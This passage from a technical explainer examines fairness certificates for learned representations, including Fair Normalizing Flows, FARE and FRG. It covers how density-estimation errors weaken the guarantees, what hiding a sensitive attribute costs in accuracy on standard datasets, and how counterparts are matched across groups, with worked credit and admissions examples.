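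The lemma assumes that the sample comes from the same densities that define the best adversary, which is a problem when the densities are estimates. The producer can make ε tiny by generating enough artificial people from the estimates, but the result then describes artificial people rather than real ones. The producer can instead apply the adversary's rule to real people held back from training. But that rule is the best one only for the estimated densities, and another rule may do better on real people. The result is therefore a lower limit on Δ rather than an upper one, as with a trained adversary, however large the sample is.

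### What errors in the densities do to the guarantee

Theorem 5.5 of Balunović and colleagues covers this gap. Write p̂₀ and p̂₁ for the estimated densities, and q̂₀ and q̂₁ for the latent densities computed from them. If each estimate is within a statistical distance of ε/2 of the truth, then

Δ(q₀, q₁) ≤ Δ(q̂₀, q̂₁) + ε

The proof has two steps. An encoder stretches the true and the estimated distribution by the same factor at every point, so it leaves the distance between them unchanged. Statistical distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so going from q₀ to q₁ directly is never longer than going by way of q̂₀ and q̂₁. The two detours add at most ε/2 each. (All distances here include the factor ½. The paper's proof omits it from the two error terms, which makes the condition stricter than necessary but leaves the theorem true.)

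Suppose the lender estimates the mean score of group 1 as 1.8, when it is actually 2. Training on that estimate gives f₁(x) = x − 1.8. Both estimated latent distributions are then standard normal, so the computed Δ is 0 and the certificate limits every adversary to a balanced accuracy of 50%. But the encoded scores of group 1 actually have mean 0.2. An adversary who guesses group 1 whenever the encoded score is above 0.1 achieves a balanced accuracy of 54%. The true Δ is 0.080, which is also the statistical distance between the estimated and true densities of group 1. The theorem allows for an equally large error in group 0, so its limit on Δ is 0.160, twice the true value.

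The lender in this example cannot know that its estimate is off by 0.080. To use the theorem, it would need an upper limit on the distance between its estimate and the true distribution, which it has never seen. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that the exact constants often cannot be obtained, but point out that some estimators, such as mixtures of normal distributions, have been proven to come close to the true distribution when the data has few features. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) objects that the densities are normally not given and generally hard to estimate. Sinigaglia and colleagues add that a poor estimate of the statistical distance can lead to a poor estimate of fairness.

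The same gap appears when auditors test a model on synthetic data. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a certificate for data from a generator extends to the real population only if someone separately bounds the statistical distance between the two. According to the paper, the problem is worse for small groups. If the overall distance is 0.02 and all of the error falls within a group that makes up 4% of the population, the distribution inside that group can be off by 0.5. This matters particularly for equalized odds, which needs accurate densities for each combination of group and label.

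### The objection from FARE

Jovanović and colleagues, who include two of the three people behind FNF, argue in *FARE* that FNF's guarantee is not yet a practical certificate. They set five requirements:

1. The limit must hold with high probability for the dataset the producer actually has. A limit that holds only on average over many possible datasets gives no assurance about this one.
2. It must hold for a finite number of records, and not just as the number approaches infinity.
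3. It must not depend on assumptions about the distribution of the data.
4. It must cover every downstream classifier. Some methods cover only one family of models, which a consumer is free to ignore.
5. Someone must have computed it on realistic data and obtained a value below 1, since a demographic parity distance can't exceed 1 anyway.

FNF fails the third criterion. Jovanović and colleagues accept that FNF would provide a practical certificate if the densities were known. But to be confident in a density estimate, a producer must assume something about the true density, such as a limit on how fast it changes between neighbouring points.

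Such assumptions can easily be false. Suppose the lender records every income as a whole number of dollars but fits a smooth density to each group. It could match the two smooth densities perfectly and compute a limit of 50%. But an adversary who knows both encoders can run z backwards through each of them. The encoder that produced z returns a whole number of dollars, while the other almost always returns a fraction. If the lender publishes z to enough decimal places, this identifies nearly everyone's group. Theorem 5.5 still holds but gives no useful limit here, because the statistical distance between a smooth density and a distribution on whole numbers is 1. The lender could weaken the attack by adding noise to the incomes or rounding z. LSAT scores in the law-school data are also whole numbers, and Balunović and colleagues treated them as continuous.

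### The case for FNF's certificate

Balunović and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tested whether the limits hold on real data. For each model in their main experiments, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to recover the attribute from the representations of real people. The limits computed from the estimated densities held and were fairly tight. On the census data, for instance, this network reached 59.56% against a limit of 61.12%.

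This is good evidence that the density estimates were not badly wrong in ways that an ordinary network can exploit. It can't show more than that, because a trained adversary reveals only what one kind of model can recover. A small network would probably miss the whole-dollar pattern, for example. Balunović and colleagues make the same criticism of adversarial training.

They also propose that regulators set the rules for density estimation. If everyone accepted the resulting densities, any producer could certify its representations against them. This would stop producers from choosing a convenient estimate and make clear who is responsible for a bad one. But regulators face the same statistical problem as producers, so their approval would not make an estimate accurate. Balunović and colleagues warn that the harm from poor density estimates is largely unexplored, especially for data with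 many features.

### Certificates from a decision tree

FARE avoids density estimation by allowing only a limited number of representations. Its encoder is a decision tree, which uses yes/no questions about people's features to sort them into k leaves. Everyone in a leaf receives the same z. In one six-leaf tree trained on US census data, a leaf held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Training favours questions that separate the labels while keeping both groups mixed in every leaf.

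With finitely many representations, the producer can simply count. If the two groups are equally large, the best adversary's balanced accuracy is the average, over all people, of the larger group's share of their leaf. In the three-band example from the beginning, group 0 makes up 50 of the 70 people in the high band, the middle band is evenly split, and group 1 makes up 50 of the 70 in the low band. The average is

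(70/200)·(50/70) + (60/200)·(30/60) + (70/200)·(50/70) = 0.65

which gives Δ = 0.3, as before. Groups of unequal size require weights.

These counts come from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for error in three steps:

1. Use the training data to estimate how large the two groups are, with a 0.5% chance of error.
2. Use a separate validation set to compute an upper limit on each group's share of each leaf. The chance that any of these limits is wrong is 4%.
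3. Use the test set to estimate how many people fall into each leaf, and average the limits accordingly, with another 0.5% chance of error.

The method gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy any adversary can achieve. Doubling this limit and subtracting 1 gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the demographic parity distance of every downstream classifier.

The margin depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose the lender knows that its groups are equally large, and its validation and test sets each contain 200 people in the proportions of the three-band table. The certified limit is then about 0.61, roughly twice the true value of 0.3. With 20,000 people in each set, the limit falls to about 0.33.

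It also depends on the number of leaves, since each leaf needs enough people for a reliable count. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of leaves in a setting that puts most weight on fairness and in one that puts most weight on accuracy. They measured the demographic parity distance of an ordinary classifier and computed the certified limit for all classifiers:

| Maximum leaves | Fairness setting: measured | Certified | Accuracy setting: measured | Certified |
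|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the accuracy setting, increasing the number of leaves from 3 to 50 more than doubled the certified limit, even though the measured distance fell. This setting also allowed leaves with as few as 10 people and held back a tenth of the training data for validation, while the fairness setting required at least 1,000 people per leaf and held back half the data.

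Part of the gap between the measured distance and the certified limit is real risk, because a consumer who sets out to discriminate can train a more unfair classifier than an ordinary one. For one encoder trained on medical claims, the measured distance was 0.262 and the certified limit 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on its representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 stayed below the limit. The certificates were weaker when the researchers reused representations of the same data for new prediction tasks. Among the representations that kept the measured distance at or below 0.05, the certified limit was 0.12 for three tasks but 0.43 and 0.57 for the other two.

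FARE gives the stronger guarantee of the two because it meets all five requirements. It loses some detail, since everyone in a leaf becomes indistinguishable.

The counting procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, including FNF's renaming of cells for categorical data. But the seven columns that Balunović and colleagues kept from the census data allow far more combinations than there are training records (24,129), so most cells would be nearly empty and the limit would be very loose. A producer could also divide the outputs of a continuous flow into a few hundred cells, publish only each record's cell, and certify those cells. This would lose much of the detail that the flow preserves, but would need no density estimate.

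### Later certificates

FARE computes its limit after training, so a producer who needs a particular limit has to try different settings until one gives it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the producer choose the limit and the confidence level in advance. Its method, FRG, trains an encoder on one part of the data, trains an adversary on the encoded records, and then tests the adversary on data used to train neither. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the adversary's demographic parity distance is within the chosen limit, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't try another encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

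Suppose the adversary outputs "1" for 53% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, in a test with 2,000 people from each group. The measured gap is 0.03, and the 90% confidence interval extends to about 0.056. The encoder passes if the producer asked for a limit of 0.08, but not 0.04.

Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six other methods 20 times each on three datasets. FRG and FARE stayed within the chosen limits in at least 90% of runs, as intended, while most of the other methods often exceeded them, especially when the classifier's task was to recover the attribute. FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the limit requested. Twenty runs are rather few for checking a failure rate of 10%, because a method that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

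FRG's guarantee also assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, an assumption FARE doesn't need. In practice the adversary is a trained network, and if a better one exists, the test can pass an encoder that it should reject. FNF was designed to remove this weakness. A smaller problem is that FRG's confidence interval comes from Student's t-test, which is only approximately valid for yes/no answers, although the approximation is good in large samples. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such approximation, but Luo and colleagues found that it gave limits too loose to be useful on their data.

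Luo and colleagues tried a version of FRG without the adversary. It limits the mutual information between z and the sensitive attribute, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The limit proved far too strict. In one example, a demographic parity distance of 0.15 went with mutual information of about 0.035, but guaranteeing that distance would have required mutual information of 0.0025. The resulting representations had a gap near zero and predicted poorly. Luo and colleagues rejected total variation as an alternative because, they said, no known function relates it to demographic parity. They were mistaken, since the total variation between the groups' representations equals the largest demographic parity distance that any classifier can produce from them. The real obstacle to using total variation is that it is hard to estimate.

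Other recent guarantees cover fewer classifiers. The guarantee from Sinigaglia and colleagues covers restricted types such as logistic regression, so a consumer with a more flexible model might still separate the groups. *AdapFair* (2024) uses flows to correct a single fixed classifier and guarantees fairness only for that classifier.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) also certifies one given classifier, but its certificate allows for limited changes in the population. The FNF and FARE certificates apply to the population that the data came from, and may no longer hold if different people start applying for loans. This method computes the greatest unfairness over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed data. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If the chosen distance is large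 enough for the sample size, this maximum also bounds the unfairness in the true population with high probability. The method assumes that the recorded labels and sensitive attributes are correct.

Rare groups remain expensive to certify in all of this work. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) derives how many records are enough for a gap measured in training to carry over to the population. The number grows with

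(1/π₀ + 1/π₁)²

where π₀ and π₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. This is 16 when the groups are equally large and about 123 when one makes up 10%, so the second case calls for nearly eight times as many records. For parity measured by mutual information, the cost also rises with the number of distinct outputs, much as FARE's limits loosen with more leaves.

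## How much accuracy does hiding the attribute cost in experiments?

In experiments by Balunović and colleagues, hiding the sensitive attribute with Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) lowered accuracy by between almost zero and 16 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Much of that variation comes from the size of the gap between the two groups' rates of positive labels.

### The datasets and the design

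All five datasets were already standard in fairness research. The last column gives the share of each group that has the label 1.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attribute | Label | Label 1, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census, 1994 | Sex | Income above $50,000 | 31% and 11% |
| Compas | Florida defendants, 2012–13 | Race | Reoffending within two years | 61% and 47% |
| Crime | US communities, 1990–95 | Racial make-up | Violent crime above or below the median | 71% and 18% |
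| Health | Medical claims | Age over or under 60 | Charlson index, a predictor of ten-year survival | 79% and 48% |
| Law School | Applications, 2005–07 | White or non-white | Admission | 29% and 22% |

The Adult rates here come from the public data. The FNF paper gives the same rates for Adult as for the law-school data, apparently by mistake. Those rates would make the overall share for Adult about 26%, but the paper reports 24.9%.

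Balunović and colleagues first fitted the density estimates. For the two categorical datasets, Adult and Compas, they used MADE, a network that models each feature of a record conditional on the features before it. They then built encoders at five values of the fairness weight γ, using 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for Adult, Compas and Crime and a similar range for the other two datasets. They ran each setting with five random seeds and averaged the results.

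On Health, a classifier's demographic parity distance fell from 0.39 to 0.08, and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. As the groups became harder to tell apart, accuracy dropped only slightly on Law School but much more on Crime.

### The comparison with adversarial training

On Adult, Balunović and colleagues compared FNF with three adversarially trained encoders. All figures are percentages:

| Encoder | Accuracy on income | Strongest adversary they trained | Computed limit for any adversary |
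|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.09 | 84.58 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90 | 85.18 | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99 | 74.50 | none |
| FNF | 84.43 | 59.56 | 61.12 |

The limit of 61.12% corresponds to a statistical distance Δ of 2 × 0.6112 − 1, or about 0.22. If the density estimates are right, no classifier trained on these representations can give men and women positive predictions at rates more than about 22 percentage points apart. That is still far from parity, but a classifier trained on the LAFTR representations could produce a gap of at least 69 points, because the adversary with a balanced accuracy of 84.58% is itself such a classifier.

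The attacks on the three rivals came from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* by Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021). Cerrato and colleagues later ran this kind of attack on a much larger scale, training eight methods on six datasets with a range of fairness weights. Automated machine-learning software then searched for the best adversary against each representation, for about 110,000 model fits in all. The adversaries predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all of the weights for the adversarially trained encoder and three other deterministic methods. Methods that add randomness or round their outputs heavily hid the attribute at high weights.

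On Compas, the adversarially trained method made reasonably fair decisions even though its representations still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when the label and the attribute are correlated, predicting the label badly makes a classifier look fair. Testing only the final decisions can therefore miss that a representation reveals the attribute.

The comparison excluded FNF because FNF needs the sensitive attribute at deployment. It included another flow method, which leaked the sensitive attribute. That method uses the same networks for every group and is designed to collect the group information in one latent variable, which it then sets to zero, so its failure is not evidence against FNF.

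The accuracy results in the Adult comparison are harder to interpret than the adversary results. FNF scored 84.43%, about 1.5 points below its rivals, while predicting a low income for everyone would score 75.4%. But FNF did no worse than an ordinary network with no fairness constraint, which reached only 84.4% on the seven columns that Balunović and colleagues kept from Adult. The rivals scored higher than even the 85.0% that an ordinary network reached on the full data, so the gap may have more to do with the choice of columns and tuning than with hiding sex.

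There are two other reasons for caution. First, each competing method is reported at only one setting, and a heavier fairness weight might have made LAFTR leak less but also lowered its accuracy. Second, Adult is a categorical dataset, for which Fair Normalizing Flows renames cells instead of training flows, so its best-known result involves no trained flow encoder. Evidence about trained flow encoders has to come from Crime, Health and Law School.

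### Why Crime is so expensive

The results for Crime show the cost at four fairness weights:

| γ | Δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.53 lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but reducing it further to 0.23 lowered accuracy by another 14. A second flow architecture, neural spline flows, gave the same figures to within 0.01.

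A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The lender from earlier had 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in group 0 and 20 in group 1 would repay. Suppose it approves 35 from each. It must then turn down at least 15 people in group 0 who would repay, and approve at least 15 in group 1 who would not. The two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.30, the difference in base rates, and better data or a better algorithm can't bring the total below that. If the lender approves 50 from each group instead, it can get group 0 entirely right, but at least 30 of its approvals in group 1 are wrong, so the minimum total is the same.

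The proof is short. Within a group, each wrong prediction changes the number of positive predictions by one, so the share of positive predictions can differ from the base rate by at most the group's error rate. Call the base rates r₀ and r₁ and the error rates Err₀ and Err₁. Getting from r₀ to group 0's rate of positive predictions takes at most Err₀. From there to group 1's rate takes nothing under exact parity, and at most Δ for any classifier trained on the representations. The last step, to r₁, takes at most Err₁. Therefore

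Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |r₀ − r₁| − Δ

In the Crime data, the base rates are 0.71 and 0.18, a difference of 0.53. When Δ is above 0.53, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem requires no errors. Below 0.53, the minimum error rises by as much as Δ falls. The measured accuracy follows this pattern closely, staying nearly flat as Δ falls to 0.53 and then dropping steeply.

The theorem explains only part of the lost accuracy. At Δ = 0.23 the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.30, an average of 15%, but FNF was wrong about 31% of the time. Ordinary training already gave an error rate of 15%. In principle some of those errors could have counted towards the minimum, but only if they were wrong negative predictions in the group with the higher base rate or wrong positive ones in the other group. FNF's error rate rose by about as much as the minimum did, as if none of the existing errors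 had counted. One likely reason is that at γ = 0.9 the classification loss has a weight of only 0.1, so matching communities that share a label does little to reduce the total loss. Another is that a small Δ restricts every possible classifier, which is stricter than requiring parity for one of them.

The same inequality helps explain the results on the other datasets. On Adult, the base rates differ by about 0.20 and FNF's limit on Δ was 0.22, so there was no reason to expect a loss of accuracy. A producer who wanted Δ near zero would have to give up more accuracy than the Adult comparison suggests.

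On Health, the base rates for older and younger patients differ by 0.31, but the classifier began with a demographic parity distance of 0.39. Its predictions therefore differed more between the groups than the real outcomes did, so the first 0.08 of the reduction should have sacrificed little accuracy. At the final distance of 0.08, the average error rate must be at least 11%. An ordinary network was wrong about 24% of the time on these features, so this minimum still allowed for a fairly small loss of accuracy.

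The difference on Law School is only 0.07, and the non-white group makes up 18% of the data. Even under exact parity, if all the required errors fell on that group, overall accuracy would need to drop by little more than a percentage point. This is a reason to be wary of the small loss there, since overall error can stay low while a minority group's error is large, as Zhao and Gordon point out.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same conflict. When the label and the attribute are correlated, some of the information that predicts the label also identifies the group, and an encoder can't both keep and remove it. They therefore train their encoder to preserve only the information that predicts the label within each group. In their experiments, when they tried to preserve all the information about the label instead, they had difficulty getting low parity distances at a reasonable accuracy.

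*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) goes further and proves that, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a fair representation can't be both "effective" (removing sensitive information an ordinary model would have used) and "harmless" (making predictions no worse). Intuitively, an ordinary model uses information about the group because it helps with prediction, so removing it makes predictions worse. Nearly all the experiments in this literature split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so they are bound to show that fairness lowers accuracy. They are much less suited to showing a benefit, such as better decisions when the recorded labels are biased.

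Biased labels are a real possibility for Crime. Balunović and colleagues attribute the difference between 71% and 18% to bias in the data, since neighbourhoods with more policing report more crime. If they are right, some of the 16 lost points are disagreements with a distorted record. But the dataset has no better record to check against, so nobody can tell how many. (As the paper describes the coding, the whiter communities would be the more violent ones. One of the two codes is probably reversed, which doesn't affect the calculation.)

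### Few features, two groups and old data

Before fitting the densities, Balunović and colleagues dropped many of the features. They trained an ordinary network before and after to see what this cost in accuracy:

| Dataset | Features kept | All features | Kept features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7 of 14 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Compas | 7 | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| Crime | 6 of 128 | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Health | 9 of 18 | 80.1% | 76.1% |
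| Law School | 3 of 7 | 88.2% | 86.4% |

On Health, preparing the data lowered accuracy as much as hiding the attribute did. If the classifier started near 76.1%, it ended near 72%, about 8 points below an ordinary network that uses all the features. Predicting the more common label for everyone gives 68%, so FNF lost roughly two-thirds of the accuracy the data could add over that baseline. This makes FNF look much less attractive than the 3.9-point loss from hiding the attribute alone. A method that doesn't need density estimates could have kept all 18 features.

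The experiments also use so few features that they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on the wide datasets that a real lender or hospital holds. The certificate depends on density estimation, which gets harder with every added feature. Sinigaglia and colleagues argue more broadly that most fairness benchmarks are low-dimensional, so researchers can't properly compare methods in realistic conditions.

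Health also has far more data than Crime, with almost 140,000 training records compared with 1,276. Crime's test set has 399 communities, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The 16-point drop on Crime is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference between γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 could be.

All the groups are binary, so several datasets had to be simplified. For Compas, Balunović and colleagues kept only Caucasian and African-American defendants. In the law-school data, everyone who isn't white forms one group. In the Crime data, a community's group depends on whether its combined Black, Asian and Hispanic share exceeds a fifth of its white share. A small Δ between two groups doesn't guarantee a small Δ between the subgroups merged within them. A representation could hide whether an applicant is white and still make it easy to pick out the Black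 applicants among those who aren't.

The data are also old. Adult describes incomes in 1994, and Crime combines 1990 census data with crime reports from 1995. ACSIncome is a more recent replacement for Adult, built from US census surveys covering all states and several years.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

Jovanović and colleagues reran FNF to compare it with FARE, the decision-tree method. They used Health and two versions of ACSIncome from 2014, one with about 184,000 records from California and one with almost 1.6 million from the whole country. For each representation, they trained a small neural network five times and reported its average accuracy and largest demographic parity distance. FARE's trade-off between the two was better than or comparable to that of FNF and the other methods. The comparison is useful evidence that FNF runs on larger and newer data, but it isn't independent,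 because two of FNF's three creators took part.

Sinigaglia and colleagues report that their characteristic-function method matches or beats FNF on Adult, Compas, Crime and Health. But their Adult figures for FNF are identical to the original ones, and they don't say they reran it. They left out Law School because they couldn't find a public copy of the data, so FNF's Law School result will be hard for anyone else to check.

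Newer work often leaves FNF out. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests fair representations from a model that needs no fitting for each new task. It compares these representations with two methods from the open-source library fairlearn, using three types of downstream classifier. One method removes linear correlation with the sensitive attribute, and the other is the 2013 prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. The new representations were competitive with both, though removing linear correlation worked best when the downstream classifier was linear. Because the comparison includes only these simple methods, it doesn't show how FNF would rank today.

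## Who in one group is matched with whom in the other?

Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) pairs every possible record in one group with a record in the other. To find a person's counterpart, the producer encodes the person with their own group's encoder and runs the result backwards through the other group's:

x̃ = f₁₋ₐ⁻¹(fₐ(x))

In the credit score example, where f₁ subtracts 2, a group 0 member with a score of 0.5 and a group 1 member with a score of 2.5 are counterparts. They share the same z, so every downstream classifier must treat them alike. A person's counterpart is usually hypothetical and doesn't appear in the dataset.

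### Equal distributions allow many matchings

Suppose f₁(x) = −(x − 2) instead of x − 2. The normal curve is symmetric, so the encoded scores of group 1 still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both encoders make Δ zero and limit every adversary to 50% accuracy, but the new one reverses the ranking within group 1. A group 1 member with a score of 3.5, higher than 93% of the group, now shares z = −1.5 with someone near the bottom of group 0. A bank that approves everyone with z above 0 still approves half of each group, but in group 1 that is now the half with the lower scores.

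With two or more features, there are infinitely many ways to match the two groups' distributions. For example, if both groups follow round normal distributions, the producer can align their centres and then rotate one group by any angle.

Demographic parity can't detect a reversal because it only compares the groups with each other. In a reversal, stronger members of group 1 are rejected in favour of weaker members of the same group. This also happens in the earlier example with three cells, where, after matching by rank, a bank that approves cells A and B lends to group 1's worst borrowers and turns down its best. If a coin toss decides between two matchings, two members of group 1 with identical records can receive different codes and therefore different decisions.

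### What determines the matching in practice

The classification loss rules out many bad matchings. If higher scores go with better repayment in both groups, the reversed encoder puts good and bad borrowers at the same z, which makes the label harder to predict. But this loss has no influence at γ = 1, and at lower values it doesn't penalize matching people who differ in ways that don't affect the label.

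In the four-cluster example, where the label is 1 if both features have the same sign, different solutions can preserve the label equally well. The solution from Balunović and colleagues reverses both features of group 1. Another reverses the first feature and adds 6 to the second. These two solutions put the members of each group 1 cluster in opposite orders on the second feature.

The flow architecture can exclude some of these options. The coupling layers described earlier multiply features by exp(s), which is always positive, so the determinant of the whole flow is also positive. Reversing a single feature would make the determinant negative, so these layers can't produce the alternative solution. But they can reverse two features at once, so if there were a third feature unrelated to the label, the flow could reverse the first and third and shift the second.

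The starting point of training matters as well. Let f₁(x) = c(x − 2), where c is the only adjustable parameter. The loss that aligns the groups is then

L₀ + L₁ = ½(c − 1/c)²

This is zero at both c = 1 and c = −1, and infinite at c = 0. Gradient descent with small steps can't cross c = 0, so a run that starts at 0.5 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.5 ends at −1, which is the reversed matching.

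Two runs can therefore have the same Δ and opposite matchings. Balunović and colleagues compared the accuracy and Δ of runs with different random seeds, but not their matchings.

### Inspecting the counterparts

Comparing densities is one way to check a matching. In the crime data at γ = 0, Balunović and colleagues found average log-densities of −4.3 for one cluster and −130.1 for its counterparts, so a typical counterpart was more than 10⁵⁴ times rarer and did not correspond to any real community. The label correlates strongly with the racial make-up of a community, and one of the six features is the percentage of white residents. An encoder trained only to predict the label can therefore predict better by keeping the groups apart. At γ = 1, communities and their counterparts were about equally common.

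This check can reveal impossible counterparts but not unreasonable ones. In the credit example, a group 0 score of 1.5 has a density of 0.130. Its counterpart is 3.5 under the original matching and 0.5 under the reversed one, and both have a density of 0.130 in group 1. The producer would have to compare the scores, not just their densities, to notice the reversal.

### Advice for rejected applicants

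Inverting the encoder also makes it possible to tell rejected applicants what they would have to change, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. Balunović and colleagues tried this on the law-school data, with encoders trained at γ = 1 and three features: LSAT score, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the college applied to. For each rejected applicant, they

1. found the nearest z in the dataset that the classifier accepts,
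2. moved in a straight line from the applicant's z towards it until the prediction changed, and
3. ran that point backwards through the encoder for the applicant's own group.

| Average increase needed | Non-white applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| GPA | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The averages include only cases in which the college stayed the same, since applying elsewhere may not be useful advice.

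Both scores go up in both groups, which is some evidence that the encoders didn't reverse them. With the reversed credit encoder, a rejected member of group 1 would be told to lower their score.

The table is not evidence that the classifier is harder on white applicants. The procedure finds the nearest accepted point in the latent space, and the same distance there can correspond to different changes in the two groups. If credit scores had a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, moving from z = 0 to z = 1 would take one point in group 0 and two points in group 1. The averages also depend on how far below the threshold the rejected applicants in each group started.

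For an individual applicant, the result describes what this classifier would accept, and the classifier only imitates past admissions decisions. The suggested change may not be the smallest that would suffice, because the method searches along one line. It may also be impossible to make, since a graduate can retake the LSAT but can't raise an undergraduate GPA.

### Is a counterpart a counterfactual?

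A counterpart can seem to show what a person's record would have looked like if they had belonged to the other group. Changing only the group label gives a poor estimate of that record. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of Bob in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. Bob is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, which would be very unusual for a woman. Using body measurements from 260 women and 247 men, they estimate that Bob would have been 177 cm tall and weighed 59 kg as a woman.

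De Lara and colleagues require a counterfactual model to give the counterparts of one group the same distribution as the other group, and to return the original person when the counterpart of a counterpart is taken. Any FNF model with Δ = 0 satisfies this, including the one that reverses the credit scores. They acknowledge that infinitely many matchings qualify and that many are inappropriate. They recommend optimal transport, which chooses the matching with the smallest average distance between people and their counterparts, usually measured as squared distance. In the credit example, the average squared distance is 4 for the original matching and 8 for the reversed one. With one feature, optimal transport keeps everyone at the same percentile.

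With more features, the closest matching can be a bad one. The table shows four matchings for the four-cluster example, and where each sends a group 0 member at (4, 4), whose label is 1:

| How group 1 is moved onto group 0 | Counterpart of (4, 4) | Counterpart's label | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 6 to the second feature | (4, −2) | 0 | 36 |
| Shift each cluster onto the one with the same label | (−2, −2) | 1 | 72 |
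| Reverse the first feature, add 6 to the second | (−4, −2) | 1 | 76 |
| Reverse both features | (−4, −4) | 1 | 80 |

Optimal transport gives the matching in the first row, which pairs nearly everyone with a person who has the opposite label. FNF's classification loss rules out that row, but it doesn't favor whichever of the other rows pair people with nearby counterparts.

*Fairness Through Matching* suggests a compromise. Its method trains a classifier to give similar predictions to matched people, and lets the designer choose the matching. One option is ordinary optimal transport. The other adds a penalty α to the cost whenever two matched people have different labels. In the table, this raises the cost of the first row to about 36 + α, so the second row wins if α is well above 36. (A flow can only approximate the second row, because it is continuous and can't pull the two clusters apart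 with a clean cut.)

The argument for nearby counterparts is that they usually belong to the same part of the population. A classifier can treat men and women equally overall but very differently among married people, and the paper proves an upper limit on such gaps that shrinks as counterparts get closer. On Dutch census data, all the methods had the same overall gap in average predictions. Among married people, the gap in positive predictions was 0.204 with ordinary optimal transport and between 0.237 and 0.372 with three other methods. Among unmarried people, the gap with ordinary optimal transport was 0.068, slightly larger than the 0.061 of the best other method. On the Adult dataset, the label penalty raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.0% and lowered the equalized odds gap from 0.027 to 0.020, but made counterparts more distant.

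A producer could apply the same idea to FNF, though Balunović and colleagues did not try this. Because the flows are invertible, the producer can easily compute the distance between each person and their counterpart, and could add the average distance to the loss.

### The causal answer

Closeness is only a stand-in for what a counterfactual is supposed to hold fixed. A structural causal model makes this explicit by computing each feature from its direct causes and a background factor particular to the person. To answer a counterfactual question, one works out the person's background factors from their record, changes the sensitive attribute, and recomputes the features. If gₐ is the function that turns background factors u into features in group a, the counterfactual record is

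g₁₋ₐ(gₐ⁻¹(x))

This has the same form as FNF's matching, with u in place of z. But FNF only requires z to have the same distribution in both groups, and nothing in its training makes z equal to the background factors.

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as a causal model in some cases. The main case is a linear model in which the attribute adds a constant to each feature, no feature affects the attribute, and no hidden factor affects both. They also compared the two methods on law-school data and found broadly similar counterparts, although the linear causal model gave some students a GPA above the maximum of 4.0.

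They also give a case where the counterfactual matching differs from the optimal transport matching. Suppose that x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = a·x₁² + u₂, where a is the group (0 or 1). A member of group 0 at (2, 1) has background factors 2 and 1, so in group 1 the same person would be at (2, 5). Optimal transport for squared distance can't produce this matching because its maps always have a symmetric Jacobian, and here x₁ affects the counterpart's second feature but x₂ doesn't affect the first.

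A different kind of flow can handle this case. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) trains a single flow on all the variables, including the sensitive attribute, ordered so that causes come before effects. Each latent variable may depend only on its own feature and earlier ones, and must increase with its own feature. These restrictions rule out rotations and reversals. If the flow fits the data perfectly, each latent variable is the true background factor, possibly on a different scale, and the change of scale cancels out when the flow runs backwards. For the person at (2, 1), the flow would correctly give (2, 5). *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) uses such flows to estimate counterfactual records in a fairness analysis.

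The method requires a correct causal order, no feedback loops and independent background factors. The last condition can fail in data about loan applicants. If men and women with the same income are not equally likely to apply, sex may be related to the background factors for income among the applicants.

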